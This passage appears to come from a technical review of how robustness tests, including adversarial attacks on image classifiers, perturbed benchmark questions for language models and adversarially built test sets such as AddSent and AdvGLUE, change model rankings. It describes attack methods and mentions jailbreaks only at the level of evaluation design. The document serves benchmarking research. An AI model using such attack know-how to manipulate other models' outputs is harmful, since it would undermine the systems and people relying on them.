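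Accuracy and adversarial robustness had a Spearman correlation of 0.44, so the more accurate models tended to lose a smaller share of their accuracy under attack. Hesse and colleagues take this as support for Yang's view that the two need not conflict, and as evidence against Tsipras's view. The evidence is weak because few of the 326 models had adversarial training, and because Tsipras's theorem limits how robust a very accurate model can be, so mediocre models can still improve a lot on both scores. When the researchers compared 11 adversarially trained models with their ordinary counterparts, the adversarially trained models had lower average accuracy (0.74 compared with 0.82) but higher robustness (0.52 compared with 0.12).

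Adversarial robustness had almost no correlation with corruption robustness (0.01) or with robustness to new domains (−0.08). An organiser who measures only blur and noise therefore learns very little about how the same models rank under attack.

To combine the nine qualities, the researchers devised the QUBA score, short for Quality Understanding Beyond Accuracy:

QUBA = (1 / Σᵢ wᵢ) · Σᵢ wᵢ · (sᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

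Here *sᵢ* is the model's score on quality *i*, *wᵢ* is the weight, and *μᵢ* and *σᵢ* are the mean and standard deviation across models. Calibration error and size count negatively. A model with a QUBA score of 1 is, on weighted average, one standard deviation better than a typical model. The means and standard deviations stay fixed, so adding a model cannot reorder those already listed, whereas adding one can when organisers average ranks. The weights add up to 6, so adversarial robustness has one eighteenth of the total weight.

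EVA02-B/14 came first with 1.08, followed by Hiera-B-Plus (1.03), ConvNeXtV2-B (0.96), Hiera-B (0.95) and EfficientNet-B6 (0.94). All five trained partly on unlabeled images. ViT-b/16 and ResNet50, two of the most widely used networks, came 124th and 214th.

Adversarial robustness contributed little to those two low rankings. ViT-b/16 scored 0.18 on it, which is about average. ResNet50 scored only 0.03, but robustness had such a small weight that this took just 0.08 off its total. Its below-average accuracy lowered the total by about 0.22, and its below-average class balance lowered it by about 0.25.

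The ranking looked stable at first. When the researchers doubled the weight of one quality or group of qualities at a time, the top five changed little, except that the Hiera family rose to the top when class balance counted double. They also recalculated the means and standard deviations from random samples of 100 models, and the average correlation between the resulting rankings was 0.97.

### A stronger attack and a new top five

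Hesse and colleagues then replaced FGSM and PGD with the stronger AutoAttack. Mean adversarial robustness fell from 0.20 to 0.04, and the standard deviation fell from 0.11 to 0.03. Adversarially trained models replaced all of the previous top five. Two of the new top five are versions of ConvNeXt-B from different research groups.

| Model | Accuracy | Robustness, FGSM and PGD | Robustness, AutoAttack | QUBA, FGSM and PGD | QUBA, AutoAttack |
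|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, version 1 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 1.45 |
| ConvNeXt-B, version 2 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 1.45 |
| ViT-B | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| Swin-B | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 1.39 |
| ViT-S | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 1.27 |

All five are less accurate than the average model, and a score of 0.36 had ranked only about 85th. They rose because the formula divides by the standard deviation, which was much smaller under AutoAttack. The first ConvNeXt-B was (0.57 − 0.19) / 0.11, or about 3.5 standard deviations, above the mean under FGSM and PGD, and (0.72 − 0.04) / 0.03, or about 23, under AutoAttack. With a weight of one eighteenth, this raised robustness's contribution to the score from 0.19 to about 1.26, which accounts for nearly all of the model's rise from 0.36 to 1.45. EVA02-B/14 could lose very little by comparison, since even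 a robustness of zero under AutoAttack would have left it with a total of about 1.0.

A quality with less than 6% of the weight thus decided the ranking. Standardising is meant to make scores in different units comparable, but it also makes each point of a score count for more when most models score nearly the same. Hesse and colleagues also leave out the top and bottom tenth of models when they calculate each mean and standard deviation. This is a sensible way to limit the effect of outliers, but here the outliers are the robust models. Suppose a dozen adversarially trained models scored about 0.7 and all the others stayed near 0.04. Including the dozen would raise the standard deviation from 0.03 to roughly 0.13. The first ConvNeXt-B would then total about 0.45, far behind EVA02-B/14.

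The same effect also occurs in the default ranking, where attacks don't cause it. SigLIP2-L/16, a model trained on images with text, had above-average accuracy (0.82) and adversarial robustness (0.32) but ranked last of 326 models. Its 882 million parameters made it 19 standard deviations larger than the mean, which alone lowered its score by 3.2.

The researchers conclude that AutoAttack doesn't suit their benchmark because it pushes nearly every model without adversarial training below 0.1. They add that reweighting would fix the problem, and they cite earlier criticism that AutoAttack's changes to images are easy to detect. They are right that the formula does not work for such a lopsided distribution. But an organiser could change the formula and keep the attack, since the collapse reflects a real weakness in the models.

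Weaker attacks spread the scores out, and some of that spread has little to do with robustness. The study included 19 networks trained with a recipe called A1, which uses 600 passes through the data and modern training techniques but no adversarial examples. Under FGSM and PGD, the weaker attacks, these networks averaged 0.47, compared with 0.12 for the same designs with standard training and 0.52 for the adversarially trained group. One of them, SENet154, scored 0.69, ahead of an adversarially trained Swin-L with 0.60. Under the stronger AutoAttack, the 19 networks averaged 0.05. Self-supervised pre-training, in which a model first learns from unlabelled images, also lost its advantage under AutoAttack. Fully fine-tuned models of this kind scored 0.24 under the weaker attacks, compared with 0.16 for their ordinary counterparts, but both groups scored 0.07 under AutoAttack.

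The comparison probably changed the perturbation limit along with the attack. The adversarially trained group averaged 0.68 under AutoAttack but 0.52 under FGSM and PGD. At the same limit, a stronger attack should not leave more images correctly classified. A limit of 4/255, which RobustBench uses for ImageNet, would fit the AutoAttack scores. If so, the ordinary models' scores collapsed under AutoAttack even though its perturbation limit was smaller.

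### Robustness curves

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, found that the ranking of models could change with the attack settings, so a comparison at one setting could mislead. They recommended replacing single robustness scores with two curves, one plotting a model's accuracy against the perturbation limit and the other plotting it against the strength of the attack, such as the number of steps or queries.

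The first curve begins at a limit of zero, where its height is the model's clean accuracy. An ordinary leaderboard therefore compares models at the left end of their curves, and a robustness leaderboard compares them at some point further right. If two models swap places between the two leaderboards, their curves must cross between those two points.

In the 11 pairs of models compared by Hesse and colleagues, the ordinary models average 82% clean accuracy and the adversarially trained ones 74%. Multiplying clean accuracy by relative robustness gives roughly 10% and 38% at a perturbation limit of 8/255, so the order reverses somewhere below that limit. A user who expects only tiny alterations may be better off with the ordinary model, but a leaderboard that uses a single limit doesn't show which model is better for that user.

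### The same networks with two kinds of training

Existing models differ in design, data and training, so comparing them mixes the effects of all three. In *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) separated design from training with NAS-RobBench-201, a benchmark for researchers in neural architecture search, who use algorithms to look for good network designs.

All the networks in it repeat a small building block with six connections, each of which performs one of five operations. This gives 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations, of which 6,466 are distinct networks. The researchers trained each distinct network adversarially three times on each of three image datasets, using seven steps of PGD at 8/255. The training took about 107,000 GPU hours. An earlier benchmark by Jung and colleagues covered the same designs with ordinary training. The table shows Spearman correlations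 between rankings on CIFAR-10, with attacks at 8/255.

| Rankings compared | Adversarial training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM | 0.989 | 0.891 |
| Clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD | 0.985 | 0.322 |
| Accuracy under FGSM and under PGD | 0.998 | 0.487 |

With adversarial training, designs that do well on clean images also do well on attacked ones, and the choice of attack makes little difference. With ordinary training, the ranking under a one-step attack still resembles the clean ranking, but the ranking under PGD does not. This is probably because PGD at this limit makes ordinarily trained networks fail on almost every image, as it did in Yang's experiments. The PGD ranking then depends on small differences in the little accuracy that remains.

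A design's accuracy under PGD after ordinary training was a poor guide to its accuracy under PGD after adversarial training, with a correlation of only 0.382. Clean accuracy after ordinary training was a much better guide, with a correlation of 0.970. Someone choosing a design to train adversarially would therefore do better to pick from the clean leaderboard and ignore how ordinarily trained versions perform under attack.

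The near-perfect correlations are partly due to the range of networks, since the collection includes many poor designs that are easy to rank. Accuracy under FGSM ran from about 40% to 70%, and the clean and robust rankings agreed less well near the top. But that disagreement made little difference in one test, where a search algorithm could look up the results of 150 networks before choosing one. Its choices averaged 47.8% accuracy under PGD when it used only clean accuracy, and 48.1% when it used accuracy under PGD directly. The network with the best average robustness in the collection had 48.2%.

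If a contest required every entrant to use the same adversarial training method and vary only the network design, ranking by clean accuracy would produce nearly the same winners as ranking by robust accuracy. Public leaderboards have no such requirement, and the result comes from small networks and images at most 32 pixels a side.

### Robust models on an ordinary leaderboard

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust models from RobustBench with that of ordinary models listed on the leaderboard site Papers with Code. It also looked for an ordinary model with the same architecture as each robust one. The table shows the mean gaps in percentage points. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

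| Dataset and attack limit | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Below best ordinary model | Below median ordinary model | Below matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

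None of the 186 robust models reached the median of the ordinary models on its dataset. The closest, an ImageNet model, fell 1.1 points short. Every robust model would therefore rank in the bottom half of these lists, however well it withstood attacks. The median is a fairly demanding standard, though, because researchers tend to submit strong models to such lists, and the two CIFAR lists have only 20 to 22 entries each.

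The best ordinary models have newer or larger designs than the robust models, so part of the gap between them has nothing to do with robustness. On CIFAR-10 with the L-infinity limit, comparing robust models with ordinary models of the same architecture reduces the mean gap from 12.0 to 7.6 points. A few robust models score higher than their matched counterparts, by 0.4 points at most.

Of Bunzel's 184 matches, 94 use a related architecture because nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for the exact one. WideResNet-70-16, for example, is matched with the smaller WideResNet-40-8. With exact matches only, the gaps are 7.9 and 4.0 points on the two CIFAR-10 tests, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 figure is based on only ten models.

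Even an exact match doesn't isolate the drop in accuracy caused by adversarial training, since the ordinary accuracies come from papers and model collections with their own training recipes. About a quarter of the robust models in the largest CIFAR-10 group also had extra training data, which probably makes the drop look smaller than it is. The drop has been shrinking over time. The mean clean accuracy of new robust models on ImageNet rose from 60.3% in 2020 to 77.4% in 2024, while the best ordinary accuracy rose from 90.2% to 91.0%.

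These gaps fit with the positive correlation among the 326 classifiers. Most of those models had ordinary training, and among such models the better ones may be slightly better at everything. Adversarially trained models form a separate cluster with lower accuracy and much higher robustness. The correlation for a whole leaderboard depends on how many models come from each cluster, which the organiser may have little control over.

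### Forecasters with faulty data

Rankings outside vision can change just as much. In *TS-Fault*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models that forecast time series such as electricity use and weather. The test damages the past data given to each model, then compares the model's forecast with the true future values. The faults are structural, meaning they imitate how real systems and sensors fail. The test places each fault in a stretch of data that is likely to matter for the forecast, but it doesn't search for the input that would hurt a particular model most.

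There are four kinds of fault:

- a brief disturbance with distorted timing
- a broken relationship between series that normally move together
- a lasting change in the series' behaviour, with data missing around the change
- a sensor failure that spreads to other series

The researchers applied each kind at five levels of severity to six datasets. They ranked the models for robustness by the median percentage increase in error. iTransformer, the third most accurate model on clean data, came last of the 21 models. TimesFM, a large pretrained model, fell from second to 18th. TCN, LSTM and GRU, older designs which ranked 16th, 14th and 12th on clean data, took the top three places for robustness. The correlation between the clean and robust rankings was −0.544.

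This negative correlation depends heavily on measuring robustness as a percentage increase in error. A small clean error can easily multiply, while a poor model's error has less room to grow. The "naive" forecaster, which repeats the last value, was the least accurate on clean data but ranked fourth for robustness, even though its average error on faulty data was the fourth highest. Ranking the models by average error on faulty data, using the published averages, puts iTransformer 11th and gives a correlation with the clean ranking of about 0.05. Clean accuracy is still not a useful predictor on that measure, but accurate models are no longer systematically worse.

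Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures rank the models differently. They prefer the median because a few extreme cases dominate the average error. LSTM and GRU do well on both measures, with the two lowest average errors on faulty data, while TimesFM does badly on both.

The kind of fault affected the rankings even more than the measure did. The correlation between clean and faulty rankings was 0.925 and 0.952 under the first two kinds, but only 0.032 and 0.055 under the last two. The first two raised no model's median error by more than 18%, so they could hardly reorder models whose clean errors differed by much more than that. The last two typically multiplied errors many times. An organiser who tested only the first two kinds would have concluded that the clean leaderboard was enough to rank models under faults.

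### Associations among available models

Re-ranking existing models takes less compute than training new ones, and it shows whether a leaderboard's order would stay the same under a particular test. It is much less reliable for explaining why one model is more robust than another, because developers choose architecture, data and training together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Many entries are also variants of the same few networks, so 326 models provide less evidence than 326 independent ones would.

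Hesse and colleagues show how much such results depend on which models are selected. When they used a set of models similar to one in an earlier study, the correlation between adversarial and corruption robustness was 0.65, compared with 0.01 across all their models. In three older networks, adversarial training was associated with a drop in one measure of calibration error from 0.27 to 0.09, but across their 11 more varied pairs, calibration became slightly worse. Wu and colleagues' experiment provides stronger evidence about cause because it varies the design while holding the training method fixed, but it covers only one family of small networks.

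Re-ranking also cannot predict performance against an attack that the testers didn't run. The A1 networks were almost level with the adversarially trained ones under FGSM and PGD. AutoAttack exposed the difference, but adaptive attacks could change the order again.

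## Experiments that re-rank language models with altered questions

Rewording test questions usually lowers language models' accuracy by a few points and leaves most of the ranking intact, but reordering the answer choices can change the ranking substantially. Two models swap places when the leader's score drops more than its rival's, by a margin larger than the original lead. A ranking is therefore stable if the alteration lowers every model's score by about the same amount or if the models' scores are far apart. Many reported rank changes involve models whose original scores were too close to show which model was better.

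### Difficulty, worst cases and answer order

In *How Robust are Model Rankings*, Mishra and Arunkumar (2021) re-ranked language models by giving difficult test items more weight, without altering any questions. HELM, an evaluation framework released in 2022, altered questions using a fixed list of perturbations, such as typing errors, and scored each item by the model's worst result on any version. This score is calculated like robust accuracy, except that the minimum is taken over a few prepared versions instead of everything an attacker might try.

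In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) altered the format of MMLU, a 57-subject exam benchmark with four answer choices per question. In one experiment with 11 models, they put the correct answer in the same position throughout the test. The table shows accuracy for three of the models.

| Model | Original order | Always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
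| Yi-34b | 73.4% | 66.2% | 75.2% | 78.1% | 73.9% |
| Llama2-7b-chat | 46.4% | 30.8% | 69.4% | 50.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama2-7b | 41.8% | 66.4% | 30.4% | 36.3% | 23.4% |
| Kendall's tau with original ranking (11 models) | | 0.455 | 0.527 | 0.527 | 0.855 |

Llama2-7b-chat rose from tenth to second when every correct answer was B, which matches the paper's headline figure of eight places. In the published scores, Llama2-7b rose even further, from last to first, when every correct answer was A.

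These moves show that models favour certain positions, but they exaggerate how fragile the ordinary ranking is. A model that always answered A would score 100% on a test where A is always right. On a normal test the correct answers are spread over the four positions, so favouring one helps on some questions and hurts on others.

Shuffling the choices at random is a fairer test. Alzahrani and colleagues did this on three subjects, after rewriting questions that had choices such as "all of the above". Yi-6b fell from third to ninth, Llama2-13b-chat rose from ninth to fifth, and tau was 0.564. But the three subjects have only about 300 questions, and most of the models scored between 24% and 40% when guessing would score 25%, so another random shuffle could easily have produced a different order.

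Replacing the letters A to D with unusual symbols reordered the models, with a tau of about 0.7. Changing the scoring method from the probability of the answer's letter to the probability of its text also reordered them. Small edits to the instructions, such as ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", barely changed the order, and tau stayed above 0.9.

### Paraphrases, synonyms and stray characters

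Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. They tested 34 models on all six wordings of each question. They then built 1,000 versions of each benchmark by picking one wording per question at random, and ranked the models by median accuracy across those versions. Tau between this ranking and the original one was above 0.9 on every benchmark.

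The models' ranking stayed stable, but their scores fell. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did better on the original wording than on the typical mixed test, five did about equally well and one did worse. Answers were less stable than rankings, with models giving the same answer to all six wordings for only 70% to 85% of questions on average, depending on the benchmark.

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, separated changes of vocabulary from changes of grammar. One set of alterations replaced words with synonyms. The other kept the words but rearranged sentences, for instance by turning an active sentence into a passive one. They tested 23 models on three benchmarks:

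- MMLU, with almost 16,000 questions
- 1,000 questions from SQuAD, where the model must find the answer in a passage from Wikipedia
- AMEGA, which has 135 open-ended questions about 20 medical cases and scores answers against clinical guidelines

Replacing words with synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy by 7.7 points on average, and rearranging sentences lowered it by 1.6. Model rankings on MMLU hardly changed under either alteration (tau was 0.98 and 0.99), but they were less stable on the other two benchmarks.

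The loss of 7.7 points probably overstates the models' weakness, because some synonyms damaged the questions. One MMLU item asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct choice, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities", even though the rewriting instructions were to keep technical terms. Someone who knows the theory can still guess the answer, but the altered item no longer tests whether a model recognises the name.

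*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports the least stable rankings. Its alterations include typing errors, split words, extra spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, added personas and paraphrases. The paper ranks six open-weight Llama and Qwen models on each benchmark before and after each alteration. A single alteration changed the order in 63% of cases.

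Here the alterations seem to have preserved the meaning well. A language model checked 2,400 examples of the four riskiest kinds of edit and found only five that removed or changed necessary information. On programming questions, however, models copied split words from the prompt into their code, which then would not run. Qwen-32B's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell from 37.2% to 0.9%, though its reasoning may have been sound.

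The most damaging word-level edit also lowered the scores of commercial models. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points and GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, lost 9.3. Neither of these 2025 models was part of the ranking comparison. In a separate test of Claude Opus 4.5 with three kinds of edit, writing out step-by-step reasoning reduced the average loss slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

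### Why the studies disagree

The table sets the results side by side. The *Brittlebench* figures are for prompts without worked examples.

| Study | Models | Alteration | Benchmarks | Agreement with original ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzahrani and colleagues | 11 | Correct answer always in one position | MMLU | tau 0.46 to 0.86 |
| Lunardi and colleagues | 34 | Paraphrases | Six multiple-choice tests | tau above 0.9 |
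| Kostić and colleagues | 23 | Synonyms | MMLU, SQuAD, AMEGA | tau 0.98, 0.93, 0.89 |
| Kostić and colleagues | 23 | Sentence structure | MMLU, SQuAD, AMEGA | tau 0.99, 0.87, 0.87 |
| Romanou and colleagues | 6 | Paraphrases | Average over benchmarks | rho 0.80 to 0.89 |
| Romanou and colleagues | 6 | Quotation marks or blank lines | Average over benchmarks | rho 0.67, 0.63 |

The studies disagree most about paraphrases, which left rankings nearly intact in one study and changed them noticeably in another. The first study reported Kendall's tau and the second Spearman's rho, which is usually higher than tau, so the gap between their results is wider than the difference between the reported figures.

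Close scores explain much of the re-ranking. In the MMLU results of Kostić and colleagues, the published scores show only two clear swaps among the 253 pairs of models when synonyms replace the original words, and the models in those pairs had been only 0.7 and 0.8 points apart. On SQuAD, GPT-4.1-nano fell from 8th to 12th. On answer similarity, the SQuAD score that matches those ranks, it had led the four models that overtook it by at most 0.4 points and then trailed them by at most 0.5. Twenty of the 23 models were within 6 points of each other on that score, whereas the top 20 on MMLU covered 29 points.

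The *Brittlebench* results fit the same explanation. The six models can also be ranked by overall score, using the paper's published averages over six benchmarks. Of the 15 alterations without worked examples, nine leave that order unchanged and six swap one adjacent pair, so rho averages about 0.98. When the researchers ranked the models on each benchmark separately, the average was about 0.82. Most of the reordering on individual benchmarks therefore disappears in the overall score. Four of the six swaps involve the same two models, Llama 3.3-70B and Llama 3.1-70B, which were 1.7 points apart on the original questions.

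The number of models matters mainly because the studies count changes differently. The 63% figure is based on counting any change in order, which a long leaderboard will almost always show. By that criterion, nearly all of the stable rankings in the paraphrase study would probably count as changed, since 34 models form 561 pairs and a tau of 0.9 allows 28 of those pairs to swap. A long list can also raise tau by including models that score near chance. Six of the 34 averaged 24%, about what guessing gives, and they are easy to rank below nearly all of the others. Pairs of one of these six and one of the other 28 make up 30% of all pairs.

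Kostić and colleagues offer a different explanation, that rankings are less stable on complex tasks. Their data can't establish this, because SQuAD and AMEGA also have far fewer questions than MMLU. The multiple-choice results from *Brittlebench* and the experiments with answer order show that a simple task format doesn't guarantee stable rankings. An easy way to find out how much of the difference in stability comes from test size would be to rank the 23 models on random samples of 1,000 MMLU questions.

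The kind of alteration affects rankings at least as much as the kind of task. Among the 18 models that scored above 60% on the original MMLU, substituting synonyms lowered every score by between 7.6 and 10.2 points. Because these losses differ by at most 2.6 points, they can reorder only models with close scores. Putting every correct answer at A had effects ranging from a 24.6-point gain to a 19.3-point loss, which is enough to reorder almost any list. In *Brittlebench*, stray quotation marks lowered Qwen-8B's score by 16.5 points and the smaller Qwen-4B's by only 7.2, so the smaller model moved ahead.

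Lunardi and colleagues averaged out much of the effect of wording by mixing six versions of each question and taking a median over 1,000 mixtures. The other studies compared one altered test with one original. An organiser who wants a stable ranking could copy Lunardi and colleagues' method, but it would hide a model's severe failures on one style of question.

### Rank changes and ordinary noise

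A benchmark contains a limited sample of the questions it could have asked, and another sample would give slightly different scores. For a model with accuracy *p* on *N* questions, the standard error, which is the typical size of this random variation, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*)

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses HumanEval, which has 164 problems, as an example. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 4 percentage points. If two models took separate tests of this size, their scores would have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

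Models on a leaderboard take the same test, which allows a paired comparison. The tester subtracts one model's result from the other's on each question and then calculates the standard error of the average difference. The variance of that difference is

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

Models tend to find the same questions hard, so the covariance between two models' results is positive, which reduces the variance of the difference in their scores. Language models may also answer the same question differently each time, which adds a second kind of noise. Testers can reduce this noise by averaging the scores of several answers to each question.

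| Method on HumanEval | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

Wang found across many benchmarks that when two models answer the same questions once each, the standard error of the difference between their scores is close to that of a single model's score. By this rule of thumb, two models near 76% on 1,000 SQuAD questions must be about 2.6 points apart to be told apart reliably. Six of the 23 models that Kostić and colleagues tested have exact-match scores between 74.9% and 77.2%, so the original test could not establish their order. On MMLU the required gap is 0.6 to 0.8 points, and the two pairs that clearly swapped places had gaps right at that limit.

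When two models with close scores swap ranks on an altered test, the closeness alone doesn't prove that the swap is noise, because the altered test uses the same underlying questions. If each model always gives the same answer to the same wording, the swap will recur whenever both versions of the test are rerun. An organiser usually wants to know whether it would also happen with new questions.

To test this, the organiser can calculate model A's lead over model B on each question in the original and altered wordings, and subtract the second lead from the first. If A leads by 2 points on the original test and trails by 1 point on the altered one, its lead has changed by 3 points. If the per-question changes have a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error with 1,000 questions is 1.9 points, and a 3-point change could easily be chance. With 16,000 questions, the standard error is about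 0.5 points and the change is clearly real. To claim that the models swapped places, the organiser also has to show that A was ahead on the original test and B was ahead on the altered one, using a separate paired test for each.

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* uses McNemar's test to check whether each model's accuracy changed significantly. The test takes the questions on which a model's result changed and compares how many went from right to wrong with how many went from wrong to right. With synonyms, the drop on MMLU was highly significant for 22 of the 23 models. This shows that the models got worse, but an equal drop for every model would produce the same result and leave the ranking unchanged.

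Experiments that reword questions also need a control for run-to-run variation. Romanou and colleagues split the variance of each model's right and wrong answers between differences in difficulty across questions and changes in the wording of the same question. Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models. But they ran each wording only once, so a model that changed its answer at random would look sensitive to wording, and they therefore treat their figure as an upper bound. As with attack success rates, repeated runs on the unaltered questions would show how much to subtract. Wang found that in paired comparisons, the variation between answers to the same question is typically larger than the variation from the choice of questions, so the correction could be substantial.

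A model can answer consistently and still be wrong, as Dynaboard's constant-answer baseline showed. Lunardi and colleagues found the same problem across paraphrased questions. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51), while among larger models they tended to be more accurate (0.79).

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, propose a margin of error that accounts for variation in both questions and their phrasing. They treat a test item as the result of two draws, first of a question and then of one of the many ways to phrase it. Ordinary benchmarks have one phrasing per question, often from the same few writers, so testers can't use them to measure how much phrasing matters. With several phrasings per question, testers can run a clustered bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the questions, keeping each question's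 phrasings together, and recalculates the score. The spread of these scores gives an interval that reflects both sources of variation.

The method assumes that the effects of phrasing average out to zero over natural wordings. Generated rewordings may not meet this condition. If they did, models should do no better on the original wording on average, but most models in the paraphrase study did. The models may have seen the original questions in training, or the paraphrases may be slightly worse questions. In either case, the interval depends on how the tester generated the rewordings.

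### Sets of possible winners

A paired test suits two models chosen in advance, but a leaderboard's winner is identified only after all the scores are in. When dozens of models are similar, the one that comes first has probably been lucky, so its score tends to be too high. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) calls this a winner's curse and proposes publishing corrected scores and a range of plausible ranks beside the raw ranking. The same effect can mislead anyone who re-ranks models with altered questions. A leader whose first score was partly luck will tend to do relatively worse on the second test, even if the alterations hurt it no more than they hurt other models.

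*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a 2026 workshop paper, estimates how often the top-ranked model is truly the best. It simulates results to match the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard and repeatedly redraws the test prompts. Depending on the task, the reported winner was the true best between 0% and 58% of the time. Separate error bars for each model don't solve this, because they don't account for selecting the highest of many scores.

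The proposed remedy is a confidence set of possible winners, from a method called multiple comparisons with the best. In outline it works like this:

1. Draw a new test of the same size from the existing questions, allowing repeats, and score every model on that same draw.
2. Repeat many times, and find out how far the gaps between models typically move by chance.
3. Choose a cutoff large enough to cover the most extreme of these movements across all models in 95% of the draws.
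4. Exclude every model that trails another by more than the cutoff.

The remaining models form the set, which should contain the true best model at least 95% of the time. On the six simulated tasks, the set contained between 8 and 35 models. The method needs only each model's score on each question, which leaderboard operators already have.

Computing the set before and after an alteration shows whether a change of leader is meaningful. If the old and new leaders belong to both sets, the test never established which was better. If the old leader drops out of the second set, the alteration has revealed something the original ranking did not show. None of the re-ranking studies above applied this check.

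Even a precise ranking depends on the mix of questions. Neuhof and Benjamini found in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* that rankings vary substantially between MMLU subjects. An organiser could therefore change which model leads by adjusting the balance of subjects, without rewording any questions.

### Rules and attackers

Most of these studies alter the questions in the same way for every model, whether or not the changes make that model fail. They measure sensitivity to wording and format, which matters to people who make typing errors or phrase a question in their own way. Someone who wants a model to fail can instead try different wordings until one works.

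In the paraphrase tests, accuracy usually fell only slightly when each question's wording was chosen at random. But 15% to 30% of questions got different answers across the six wordings, so at least one answer to each must have been wrong. Someone who could choose the wording could therefore make the average model fail on at least that share of questions, before counting those to which it gave the same wrong answer every time. On MMLU, combining some pairs of edits in *Brittlebench* lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either edit did alone.

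HELM's worst-case score comes closer to robust accuracy, but its perturbations are chosen before anyone sees how a model responds. AdvGLUE, another language benchmark, comes closer still because its edits are aimed at particular models. Stability under rewording is also a poor measure of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules. Among the 326 image classifiers, robustness to blur and noise had almost no correlation with robustness to attacks, and these studies give no evidence that language models are different.

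## Studies of how to put adversarial examples in held-out test data

Test designers have put adversarial examples into held-out data in five main ways. They used rules to add distracting text, stored examples produced by attacking a few source models, selected natural items that a model gets wrong, paid people to write items against a live model, or ran a new attack on each entrant. All five make a test much harder. But a test built from one model's mistakes is hardest for that model and closely related models, so the choice of source model can change the ranking. The answer key also needs checking, because many changes to a text change the correct answer.

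### Distracting sentences added by rule

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, altered SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia. They ended each paragraph with an added sentence that looks like an answer to the question but isn't one. In one example, the question is which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer in the paragraph is John Elway. After they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", a strong model of the time answered "Jeff Dean".

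Their method, AddSent, has four steps:

1. Change what the question asks, by replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms and replacing names and numbers with similar ones.
2. Pick a fake answer of the same type as the real one, such as another person's name.
3. Combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 grammar rules.
4. Have five crowdworkers correct the sentence separately, and three others remove versions that are ungrammatical or contradict the real answer.

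AddSent then tries every approved sentence on the model under test and keeps the most damaging one. A variant, AddOneSent, picks an approved sentence at random without running any model, so every entrant can get the same test items.

Across 16 published models, the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75.4 to 46.6 with AddOneSent and to 36.4 with AddSent. People's scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 with AddOneSent. Jia and Liang checked 100 failures by hand and found one added sentence that could count as a real answer.

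The published scores give a Kendall's tau of 0.45 between the original ranking and the AddOneSent ranking. One model rose from seventh to first and another fell from second to tenth. Much of this reordering involves close scores, since the models ranked second to ninth were within about 3 points of each other on 1,000 questions. But the two versions of one design, Mnemonic Reader, both scored at least 5 points higher than all the other models, which is harder to attribute to chance.

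Up to eight people work on the added sentences for each question. The main thing that can leak is the rule for writing and placing these sentences. When Jia and Liang trained a model on paragraphs with AddSent-style sentences, its score under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the same model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the usual fake answers.

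### Stored attacks that people have checked

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built the AdvGLUE test set from five language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They took items from the public development sets of GLUE and attacked three source models: BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTas. The attacks introduced typos, swapped words for near-synonyms or rearranged sentences. Each altered item then had to pass three checks:

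1. It had to fool the other two source models as well as the one it was made against.
2. It had to stay close to the original. For word-level attacks, this meant changing at most 15% of the words.
3. Five crowdworkers labelled it. At least four had to agree, and their label had to match the original answer.

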